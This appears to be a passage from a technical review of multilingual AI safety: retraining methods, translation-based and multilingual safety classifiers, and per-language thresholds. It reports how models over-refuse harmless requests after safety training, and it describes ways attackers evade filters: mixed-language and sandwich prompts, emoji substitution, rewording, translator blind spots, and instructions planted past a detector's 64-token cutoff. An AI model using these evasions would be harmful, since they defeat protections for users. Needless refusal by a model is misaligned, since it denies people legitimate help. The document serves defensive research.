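| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 72.0 → 63.6 | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 61.6 → 61.7 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
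| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 67.1 → 62.3 | 83.0 → 76.2 |

Attack success fell sharply for all three models, but their maths scores also fell by 7 to 16 points. The researchers suspect that this drop came from the general instruction data they mixed in, which made up about three-quarters of the fine-tuning data. Azime and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on AfriGuard data lowered one model's score for cultural understanding.

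Olmo also began refusing one in five requests labelled harmless. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. But Olmo had refused under 3% of the same requests before training, so it became more cautious.

### Transferring refusals from English

Good safety examples are hard to produce in Swahili, and machine translation adds errors. Several methods therefore use the model's own behaviour in English as a guide. They follow roughly the same steps:

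1. Take a harmful request that the model handles well in English, and translate it into Swahili.
2. Run both versions through the model and compare something it computes, such as the probability of a refusal.
3. Adjust the weights so that the Swahili result moves closer to the English one.
4. Check that the model still performs well on ordinary tasks.

**Matching the reward gap.** Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, compare how strongly the model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one. For a request $x$ with a safe answer $y_w$ and an unsafe answer $y_l$, they define the reward gap as

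$$RG = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives an answer and $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. Dividing by length is important because refusals tend to be short and harmful answers long.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. Training reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\beta\, RG^{t} - RG^{d})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h^{d} - h^{d}_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2\big].$$

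The first term pulls the gap in the target language, $RG^t$, towards $RG^d$, the original model's gap in its dominant language (usually English). The constant β sets the scale. The second term keeps the model's English activations, $h^d$, close to their original values.

In an invented example, the safe answer averages −0.6 per token in English and the unsafe one −2.1, a gap of 1.5. In Swahili, the averages are −1.4 and −1.5, a gap of 0.1. With β = 1, the first term is (0.1 − 1.5)² = 1.96. If training widens the Swahili gap to 1.3, the term falls to 0.04. Once the gaps match, the term is zero and no longer changes the model, whereas training towards a large fixed gap badly damaged general ability in the researchers' tests.

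Zhao and colleagues used only 100 pairs of answers per language, translated into six languages. On MultiJail, Llama's average attack success rate fell from 31.9% to 6.0%, compared with 14.7% after DPO on the same data. Gemma 2 9B's fell from 11.0% to 6.8%. On tests of general ability in the six languages, Llama's knowledge score fell slightly, from 45.4 to 44.7, and its maths score rose from 40.1 to 44.7.

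A later test, in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found no such improvement. On MultiJail's non-English prompts, a public MPO version of Llama had an average attack success rate of 3.9%, compared with 3.3% for the original Llama. Zhao and colleagues counted every answer except a meaningful refusal as a successful attack, even if it was irrelevant, while the later test counted only unsafe compliance. MPO may therefore have mainly replaced irrelevant answers with refusals. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues also measured a large drop in English, where irrelevant answers should be rare. Their grader was probably also stricter.

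The method also depends on a good reference language. When Zhao and colleagues used Bengali as the reference for Llama, the average attack success rate rose to 58.2%. For Qwen2.5, Chinese worked better than English. English is probably a poor reference for models that are least safe in English, as Zhang and colleagues found Grok to be.

**Aligning representations.** Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, add a term called the multilingual consistency loss to existing safety training. As Lemofouet and colleagues describe it, the method needs no example answers in the target languages. The loss makes the model's representations of the same prompt in different languages more collinear, meaning that they point in more similar directions. A common measure of this for two vectors $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

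$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

The cosine ignores length, which could matter for refusals. The invented model from earlier refuses when a request scores above 4 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). An English request with activations (5, 5) scores 7.0, so the model refuses it. A Swahili version with activations (2, 2) points in the same direction as the English one but scores only 2.8, so the model would answer it. Real models rescale their activations between layers, which may reduce this problem.

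Bu and colleagues report better safety across languages in several kinds of model, with limited effect on general ability. In a later comparison on Gemma, *One Anchor for All* (2026) reports attack success rates of about 10.6% with the consistency loss and 6% with its own method, which retrains a small set of neurons. That study tested models that take both images and text, so its rates aren't comparable with those for MPO.

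**Learning from the English version.** Qin and colleagues also need only translated requests, with no example answers in any language. They run the same model with two prompts: the first contains a request in Javanese, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Javanese, and the second contains only the Javanese request. Training moves the next-token probabilities from the second prompt towards those from the first.

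A token gets more weight in training when the first run's confidence is high and the second run gives the token a low probability. If the first run's confidence is 0.9 and the second run gives the token a probability of 0.2, its weight before scaling is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. If the second run gives it 0.95, the weight is 0.045. Training therefore concentrates on the few words that turn an answer into a refusal. Qin and colleagues report that the method outperformed existing ones, worked in languages outside the training data and preserved general ability.

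### Copying refusals from a stronger model

A developer could also train a model on refusals from a more capable one. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2026 study that trained open multilingual models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Training on the unfiltered responses raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 percentage points. The study attributes this increase to ambiguous refusals of borderline requests. For example, an answer that declines and then gives some of the information anyway could teach a model to do the same.

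Removing the ambiguous responses reduced the damage. RefusEU filtered its data more strictly from the start, keeping a refusal only if two safety classifiers both labelled it safe. All 1,200 samples then checked by hand were valid refusals.

### Training where meaning is shared across languages

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, use no safety examples in low-resource languages. Their method relies on a pattern in how models process text. In the early and late layers, activations cluster mainly by language, while in the middle layers, they cluster mainly by meaning. LASA works in three stages:

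1. **Find the layer.** The researchers run the same requests through the model in several languages. At each layer, they calculate one silhouette score with requests grouped by meaning and another with requests grouped by language. They choose the layer where the first exceeds the second by the most. In seven models, it was between 44% and 68% of the way through.
2. **Train a classifier there.** A small network learns to label requests harmful or harmless from the activations at that layer. Its training data is in English, Chinese and Korean.
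3. **Connect it to the answer.** When the classifier detects harm, the system gives the model a sentence stating that the request is harmful and that it should refuse in the user's language. Fine-tuning teaches the model to act on this.

The comparison methods in this table also trained only on English, Chinese and Korean. KTO is a form of preference training that uses individual good and bad answers instead of pairs. The figures are attack success rates on MultiJail, and the averages cover ten languages:

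| | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | Qwen2.5 7B, average | Qwen2.5 7B, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.0% | 46% | 12.5% | 56% |
| KTO | 3.4% | 19% | 7.8% | 57% |
| MPO | 5.3% | 28% | 8.1% | 46% |
| LASA | 1.7% | 8% | 2.5% | 13% |

Ordinary training in three languages accounts for most of the improvement in Llama's average. LASA's main advantage is in Swahili, especially for Qwen, where KTO had no effect. The grader was least reliable in Swahili, where it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, compared with at least 95% in the other languages. Errors of that size are still unlikely to explain a drop from 56% to 13%. General ability held up, with multilingual knowledge scores rising slightly for Llama and by almost 10 points for Qwen.

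LASA still depends on how well the model understands a language. Across the Qwen2.5 models, the classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's score on a Swahili knowledge exam, then levelled off. Balani and Panda found that Qwen2.5 7B barely represents harm in Amharic, and in such languages the classifier may have little signal to use.

LASA's effect on harmless requests that look harmful is also unknown, because Yang and colleagues tested only requests that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. The harmless training examples also come from a different collection than the harmful ones, as in the steering study by Aziz and colleagues.

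### Changing a small part of the model

Other methods try to find the few components that matter most for safety and change only those. Lemofouet and colleagues describe two examples:

- **Soteria** (2025) identifies the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contribute most to harmful answers in each language, and steers only those. It greatly reduced harmful answers while preserving the quality of the model's writing, even in low-resource languages.
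- **Sparse weight editing** (2026) finds a small set of weights that matter for safety. It then calculates, in one step and without further training, a change that moves harmful requests in low-resource languages towards the representations that trigger refusals in a high-resource language. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 in eight languages, it reduced attack success with a negligible effect on reasoning.

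*One Anchor for All* uses English safety data to retrain only neurons that affect safety in several languages. In Qwen, this cut the attack success rate from 27.7% to 8.1% in one test setting and from 18.4% to 5.9% in the other.

These methods take little compute, and because they change the model only slightly, they should be less likely to damage its other abilities. They can still need some data in the target language. For example, the steering method from Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts per language. Qin and colleagues warn that steering methods often work less well on new datasets.

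### How the trials compare

None of the four trials with the most detailed results meets the whole standard. A dash means that the main tests did not cover the item:

| | Languages outside training | Harmless requests | Mixed-language text | Attackers who adapt | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSafeTemp | 16 | Yes | – | – | 8B |
| RefusEU | 11 (English-only training) | – | – | – | 70B |
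| MPO | – | – | Yes | – | 9B |
| LASA | 7 | – | – | – | 32B |

MSafeTemp has the best evidence on whether protection extends to languages outside the training data. The attack success rate against Llama fell from 16.0% to 2.0% in the training languages and from 16.0% to 2.1% in the 16 others. Several of those 16, such as Catalan and Bosnian, have close relatives in the training data. In Hausa, which has none, the rate against Apertus fell only from 11.1% to 6.9%.

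Including a language in training doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Olmo's rate in Amharic, a training language, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, possibly because the model's Amharic had been too poor to help anyone before training.

Safety gains can also fail to transfer at all to languages outside the training data. When Qin and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B with data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, attack success fell from 22% to 9% in Bengali, but it rose from 20% to 36% in Javanese and stayed at about 95% in Swahili.

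**Harmless requests.** Only MSafeTemp measured whether the model started refusing requests it should answer. This check is most clearly needed for RefusEU. When *How I Aligned Your Model* tested a public RefusEU model on MultiJail, the attack success rate was 0.0% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese combined, although the model had not been trained on any of them. This could mean that its safety training transferred very well to those languages, or that it refuses harmless requests in them too.

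**Mixed languages.** Zhao and colleagues tested MPO on the code-switched prompts from Yoo, Yang and Lee. The attack success rate fell from 18.1% to 1.6% on Llama and from 4.8% to 1.9% on Gemma. Those prompts are artificial blends of languages, so the result may not carry over to everyday Hinglish.

All four trials used prompts prepared in advance, but a real attacker could keep rewording a request until the retrained or steered model answered it. Small changes in wording can be enough. In tests of existing models, *How I Aligned Your Model* filled the same sentence templates with different harmful terms. Trying only one term per template missed about half of the templates that could draw an unsafe answer.

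Yang and colleagues also tested attacks that replaced words with emoji. LASA let through 3% of these attacks when the emoji conveyed the meaning clearly and 11% when they only hinted at it. One of the simpler training methods let through only 4% of the vague ones.

**Model size.** LASA kept average attack success at around 4% in Qwen models from 7B to 32B. In RefusEU, the only one of the four trials to include a 70B model, the better choice of training data changed with model size, so developers can't assume that the best training mixture for an 8B model will also be best for a much larger one.

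## Trials of translation and multilingual classifiers

A developer who rents a model from another company usually can't retrain it, but can still change the filters around it. The developer can translate each message into English and run an English classifier on the translation, or use a classifier trained on many languages.

### Translating into English first

Translation gives an operator access to English classifiers, which have the most training data. But it adds a step that can fail. Suppose that 90% of harmful prompts keep their meaning in translation, and that the English classifier catches 90% of those. Recall is then

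$$0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%,$$

plus any chance hits among the prompts that lost their meaning. If the classifier flags one in ten of those anyway, recall rises to 82%. A classifier that reads the original language only has to beat 82% at the same false-positive rate to be the better choice, even if it never reaches the 90% that the other one manages in English.

Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, tested the approach at Meta on online comments in 17 languages, which people had labelled as toxic or not. For each language, they took the best combination of translator and classifier and compared it with the best classifier that read the original text. In the main comparison, they left out classifiers trained on data from the same source as the test. These are some of the AUCs:

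| | Original text | Translated text |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Translation won in 13 of 16 languages. It won in only three of the seven languages that had a classifier trained on matching data.

In four of the 13 wins, as in Telugu and Malayalam, both scores are below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Hindi and Hebrew also scored below 0.5. Five of these six languages come from a single dataset, and when even the best classifier does worse than chance on a whole dataset, reversed labels are a likely cause. If the labels were reversed, the same scores would favour the original text in all four wins. Translation won in nine of the ten languages with scores above chance, but none of the ten is low-resource.

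Lemofouet and colleagues cite this study as evidence that translation beats multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. The study reports that translation won in six of seven low-resource languages, but against Llama 3.1 8B acting as a judge. If the seven are the languages with the least web text, they are Amharic and the six that scored below chance. Amharic's AUC of 0.99 is also hard to believe, because it was the highest of any language even though Amharic had the least web text and a small Llama model did the translating.

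Translation also had an advantage in the comparison because Bell and colleagues could choose from several translators as well as several classifiers. With one classifier fixed, translation still performed better in 12 of 16 languages. The benefit was larger in languages with more web text and better translation, and the researchers warn that the method could widen the gap between well-served and badly served languages.

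*Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections that translates each prompt into English. The detector then combines three scores: the prompt's similarity to stored attacks, the output of a trained classifier, and the output of a general model that judges whether "harmful" or "safe" better describes the prompt. A person reviews uncertain cases and can add confirmed attacks to the store without retraining.

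Hasan and colleagues describe the system as covering more than 100 languages, but they report results only for English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi. They write that it detected more than 96% of attacks throughout, but their lowest figure is 94.3%, for Arabic prompts sent to Mistral 7B. The rate for Arabic prompts sent to GPT-4o was 97.5%. A filter that screens prompts before they reach the model should catch the same share whichever model receives them, so the two rates probably come from different prompts or settings.

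The system wrongly flagged between 0.6% and 2.1% of harmless prompts, with the highest rate in Hindi, and took about 50 milliseconds per prompt. Hasan and colleagues credit the translation step for the multilingual results, but they did not repeat the test without it. The system cuts each prompt to 64 tokens, so the trained classifier would never receive an instruction planted further down a web page.

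### How translation fails

When a translation loses the harmful meaning, it misleads only the filter, because the assistant still reads the original. A mistake like the one in MultiJail's Bengali version, where "drugs" became "medicine", would make a harmful request look like a pharmacy question to the filter. An attacker can search for wording that the assistant understands but the translator gets wrong.

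Slang and insults are especially likely to lose their meaning in translation, because many have no direct English equivalent. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a method by Ge and colleagues (2025) designed specifically to preserve the toxicity of Singlish text, which ordinary translation methods can lose. When text is mixed or respelled, a translator that expects one source language may leave parts untranslated, such as Hindi written in Latin letters. If a translator doesn't cover a language, it may treat the text as a related language and produce a fluent but wrong translation.

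A language model used as a translator may also refuse the task. Bell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B declined to translate some toxic comments, which are the ones a filter is meant to catch. Fine-tuning the model on translation examples reduced refusals in every language and eliminated them in a sample that people checked. But it improved detection mainly in high-resource languages and could lower it in low-resource ones. An operator could treat a refusal to translate as a warning sign, though this would cause more false alarms on sensitive but harmless subjects.

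Finally, translating every message costs money and adds a delay. The delay is worse for responses because assistants usually display an answer as they write it, but a translator needs at least a full sentence.

### Classifiers trained on many languages

A multilingual classifier reads the original text, so it avoids these problems when it runs, but its developers usually still depend on machine translation for training data.

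In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, none of them low-resource. About three-quarters of the examples came from translating an English safety dataset, and the rest were real conversations with chatbots. Adding the real conversations raised the main model's average F1 on outside multilingual benchmarks only from 74.6 to 74.9. Removing the worst translations did not reliably help either.

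On MultiJail, which includes low-resource languages, PolyGuard's F1 was 94 in English and 86 in the other languages. On Yoo, Yang and Lee's prompts, which mix languages, it was 89. On a second set of prompts, F1 fell from 88 in English to 83 when the prompts were translated, but only to 85 when they mixed languages, perhaps because the classifier handled the remaining English words better.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Chinese and English make up 49% of its 1.19 million training examples, and thirteen languages account for 94%. The developers translated material into 15 additional languages, but the report doesn't state what share of the final set is translated. The classifier was probably trained on few or no safety examples in most of the 119 languages, and for those it probably relies on the underlying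 Qwen3 model's ability in the language.

That seems to work better than one might expect. These are F1 scores on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts, with the last column averaged over 30 languages that the report doesn't list separately:

| | English | Arabic | 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict mode) | 92.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.2 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
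| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 46.6 | 46.0 |

WildGuard, which was trained only on English, did best in English and very badly in Arabic. Multilingual training clearly helps, though an average over 30 languages could hide far worse results in some of them.

PolyGuard's Arabic score also depends on the kind of harm. When Sabadin and colleagues tested it on hateful statements without slurs, its AUC was 0.87 in English, 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin letters, although PolyGuard was trained on Arabic and Hindi.

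**CultureGuard.** Translated examples keep their English setting, so Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, tried adapting them first. Their method at the chip company Nvidia has four steps:

1. A language model picks out the English examples that depend on a particular culture.
2. A second model rewrites these for another culture, changing details such as names, food and festivals. Four models then vote on whether the new version is harmful, and the researchers keep it only if the vote matches the original label.
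3. Google Translate puts the examples into eight languages. Joshi and colleagues chose it partly because, unlike language models, it doesn't refuse harmful text.
4. A filter translates each example back into English and discards it if a classifier's verdict has changed.

The resulting dataset had 386,661 examples in nine languages, including English. Across eight tests, a classifier trained on the adapted data averaged an F1 of 82.8, compared with 81.7 for one trained on plain translations. Nearly half of that small gain came from one test, a set of prompts translated from English, where local knowledge should matter little. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied data.

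Joshi and colleagues report that training on four or more languages helped the classifier with languages it had not seen, but these were languages such as Italian, Korean and Finnish. In UbuntuGuard's later test, CultureGuard did much worse in African languages than in English.

### Classifiers that reason and classifiers for one place

Some classifiers write a short explanation before giving a verdict. In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) trained one on about 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. GPT-4o-mini wrote the translations and explanations in the training data.

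After ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts, introducing harder prompts in stages. They created these prompts by having GPT-4o-mini add slang and local references to the translated prompts. They then translated the results back into English and measured their similarity to the originals. Less similar prompts entered training later.

They also tested two attacks built from MultiJail. One mixes languages within a request, and the other, called a sandwich attack, places the request among harmless text in low-resource languages. The table gives F1 scores before and after each attack. GuardReasoner is a reasoning classifier trained only on English.

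| | English | Mixed languages | Before sandwich | After sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 98.2 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 92.4 |
| GuardReasoner | 95.4 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.8 |
| WildGuard | 95.2 | 81.8 | 62.8 | 45.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.7 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 8.7 |

GuardReasoner and WildGuard were both trained only on English and scored about the same in English. Mixing languages lowered the score of GuardReasoner, the reasoning classifier, by 2 points and that of WildGuard by 13. Reasoning may therefore help with unfamiliar text, although the two classifiers also differ in their base models and amount of training data.

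MultiJail contains only harmful requests. Unless the researchers relabelled some as safe, these F1 scores depend only on recall, and MrGuard's 96.7 corresponds to a recall of about 94%. The test would then not measure how often MrGuard flags an ordinary message in Hinglish.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they generated no training data in low-resource languages. Rewarding the classifier for reasoning in the user's language brought no clear gain in accuracy. Without that reward, the classifier mostly reasoned in English and did slightly better on two of three benchmarks.

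Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same classifier and benchmark. For Llama Guard 3 on XSafety, Kumar and colleagues report an F1 of about 26 outside English, Joshi and colleagues report 41 across languages, and Yang and colleagues report about 61. XSafety was designed to test chatbots' answers, so the teams may have disagreed about which of its prompts count as harmful.

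Lemofouet and colleagues also describe ConsistentGuard (Chen and colleagues, 2025), a classifier that reasons before deciding. One stage of its training aligns its reasoning across languages. It reportedly outperforms larger classifiers after training on only 1,000 examples.

LionGuard 2 (Tan and colleagues, 2025) is a small classifier for Singapore, trained on Singlish and on locally defined categories of harm. It outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks. Adding naively translated training data made it worse, although such data had greatly improved MLJailDe, the jailbreak detector, and PolyGuard did well when trained almost entirely on translations. The difference may lie in the text each classifier has to handle. MLJailDe's test prompts were themselves translations, whereas a translation into standard Malay or Tamil looks little like a message from a Singaporean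 teenager.

### A threshold for each language

The same threshold can have very different effects in two languages. Sabadin and colleagues ran a multilingual toxicity classifier on harmless statements that resemble hate, and its typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag the typical Portuguese statement but not the French one.

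Qwen3Guard labels each prompt safe, controversial or unsafe, and operators choose whether to block the controversial ones (strict mode) or let them through (loose mode). On RTP-LX, switching the 8B version from strict to loose lowers F1 from 92.1 to 74.8 in English, but from 83.9 to 43.9 in the 30 other languages. An operator who tested both modes only in English could easily accept the drop there without knowing that it is more than twice as large in the other languages.

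Strict mode can also do worse than loose mode. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a rival classifier, reports that the same version of Qwen3Guard averaged 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode on a multilingual test. Sabadin and colleagues found that when controversial statements were counted as flagged, the smallest version wrongly flagged 78–85% of the harmless look-alikes in ten of their 11 languages.

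An operator can set a threshold for one language as follows:

1. Collect harmless messages from ordinary users of the language and have native speakers check them.
2. Run the classifier on them and choose the threshold that flags only a tolerable share, such as 1%.
3. Measure recall at that threshold on harmful messages in the same language.

Suppose a classifier flags 40% of harmless Portuguese messages and 95% of harmful ones at a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.95 might cut false alarms to 1% but also cut recall to 50%. If 50% is too low, the operator needs a better classifier or another layer of defence, since no threshold will give both few false alarms and high recall.

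Setting thresholds and comparing languages both take a lot of data. With 300 harmless messages, a threshold that flags 1% of them depends on the three highest scores. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that a tester comparing languages needs about 200 cases in each to have an 80% chance of noticing that one has an error rate of 20% when the others have 10%. Noticing a rate of 15% takes about 800 cases in each.

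Separate thresholds also require the system to identify the language, which is hard in short or mixed messages. An attacker could then write in whichever language has the lowest recall. For a message in two languages, the operator could apply the lower threshold, but bilingual speakers would get more false alarms.

### Choosing an option

These results suggest different starting points for different kinds of traffic:

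| Language and traffic | Starting point | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Widely used language, ordinary chat | Multilingual classifier | Both error rates in that language |
| Low-resource language with a good translator | Translation alongside a multilingual classifier | Whether harmful meaning survives translation |
| Everyday mixed language | Local classifier trained on real messages | False alarms on ordinary mixed text |
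| Web pages and documents | Multilingual injection detector | Short attacks deep in long text |
| No working translator or classifier | Human reviewers and limits on what the assistant can do | How many messages reviewers can handle |

Using translation and a multilingual classifier together can catch more than either one. If they catch 81% and 70% of harmful prompts and their misses are unrelated, the share that at least one of them catches is

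$$1 - 0.19 \times 0.30 \approx 94\%.$$

Using both methods also adds to the false alarms. If each wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, together they could flag nearly 4%. Their misses are probably correlated too, because a rare slang term may cause both to fail.

A reasoning classifier is slower because it has to write its explanation first. A busy service could run a small classifier on every message and send only the ones it flags to the reasoning classifier. But if the small classifier flags 60% of harmful messages in Hausa, the combined system can't catch more than 60%. For languages where the small classifier is weak, the operator could send every message to the reasoning classifier.

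The most cautious option is to offer the service only in tested languages. Suppose that 10,000 messages a day arrive in Hausa, ten of them harmful, and that the filter catches four. Refusing all Hausa messages would stop the other six but also turn away 9,990 harmless ones. A patient who speaks only Hausa would be unable to use the service, while an attacker who knows English could switch languages. The model might also have refused some of the six anyway.

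Such a rule could also exclude far more people than the operator expects. If a company served only languages with a stated test for both the attack filter and the model's refusals, it would have to turn away Japanese speakers as well as Yoruba speakers, based on the lists published by AWS and Anthropic. People who mix languages might lose access from one message to the next, depending on how the language detector classified each one.

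An operator can instead keep the service open and limit the damage from a missed attack, for instance by not letting the assistant send emails or open private files in conversations that the filters can't check reliably. Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to human reviewers who speak them. With users' consent, the operator could also use the messages these reviewers label to set a threshold for each language.
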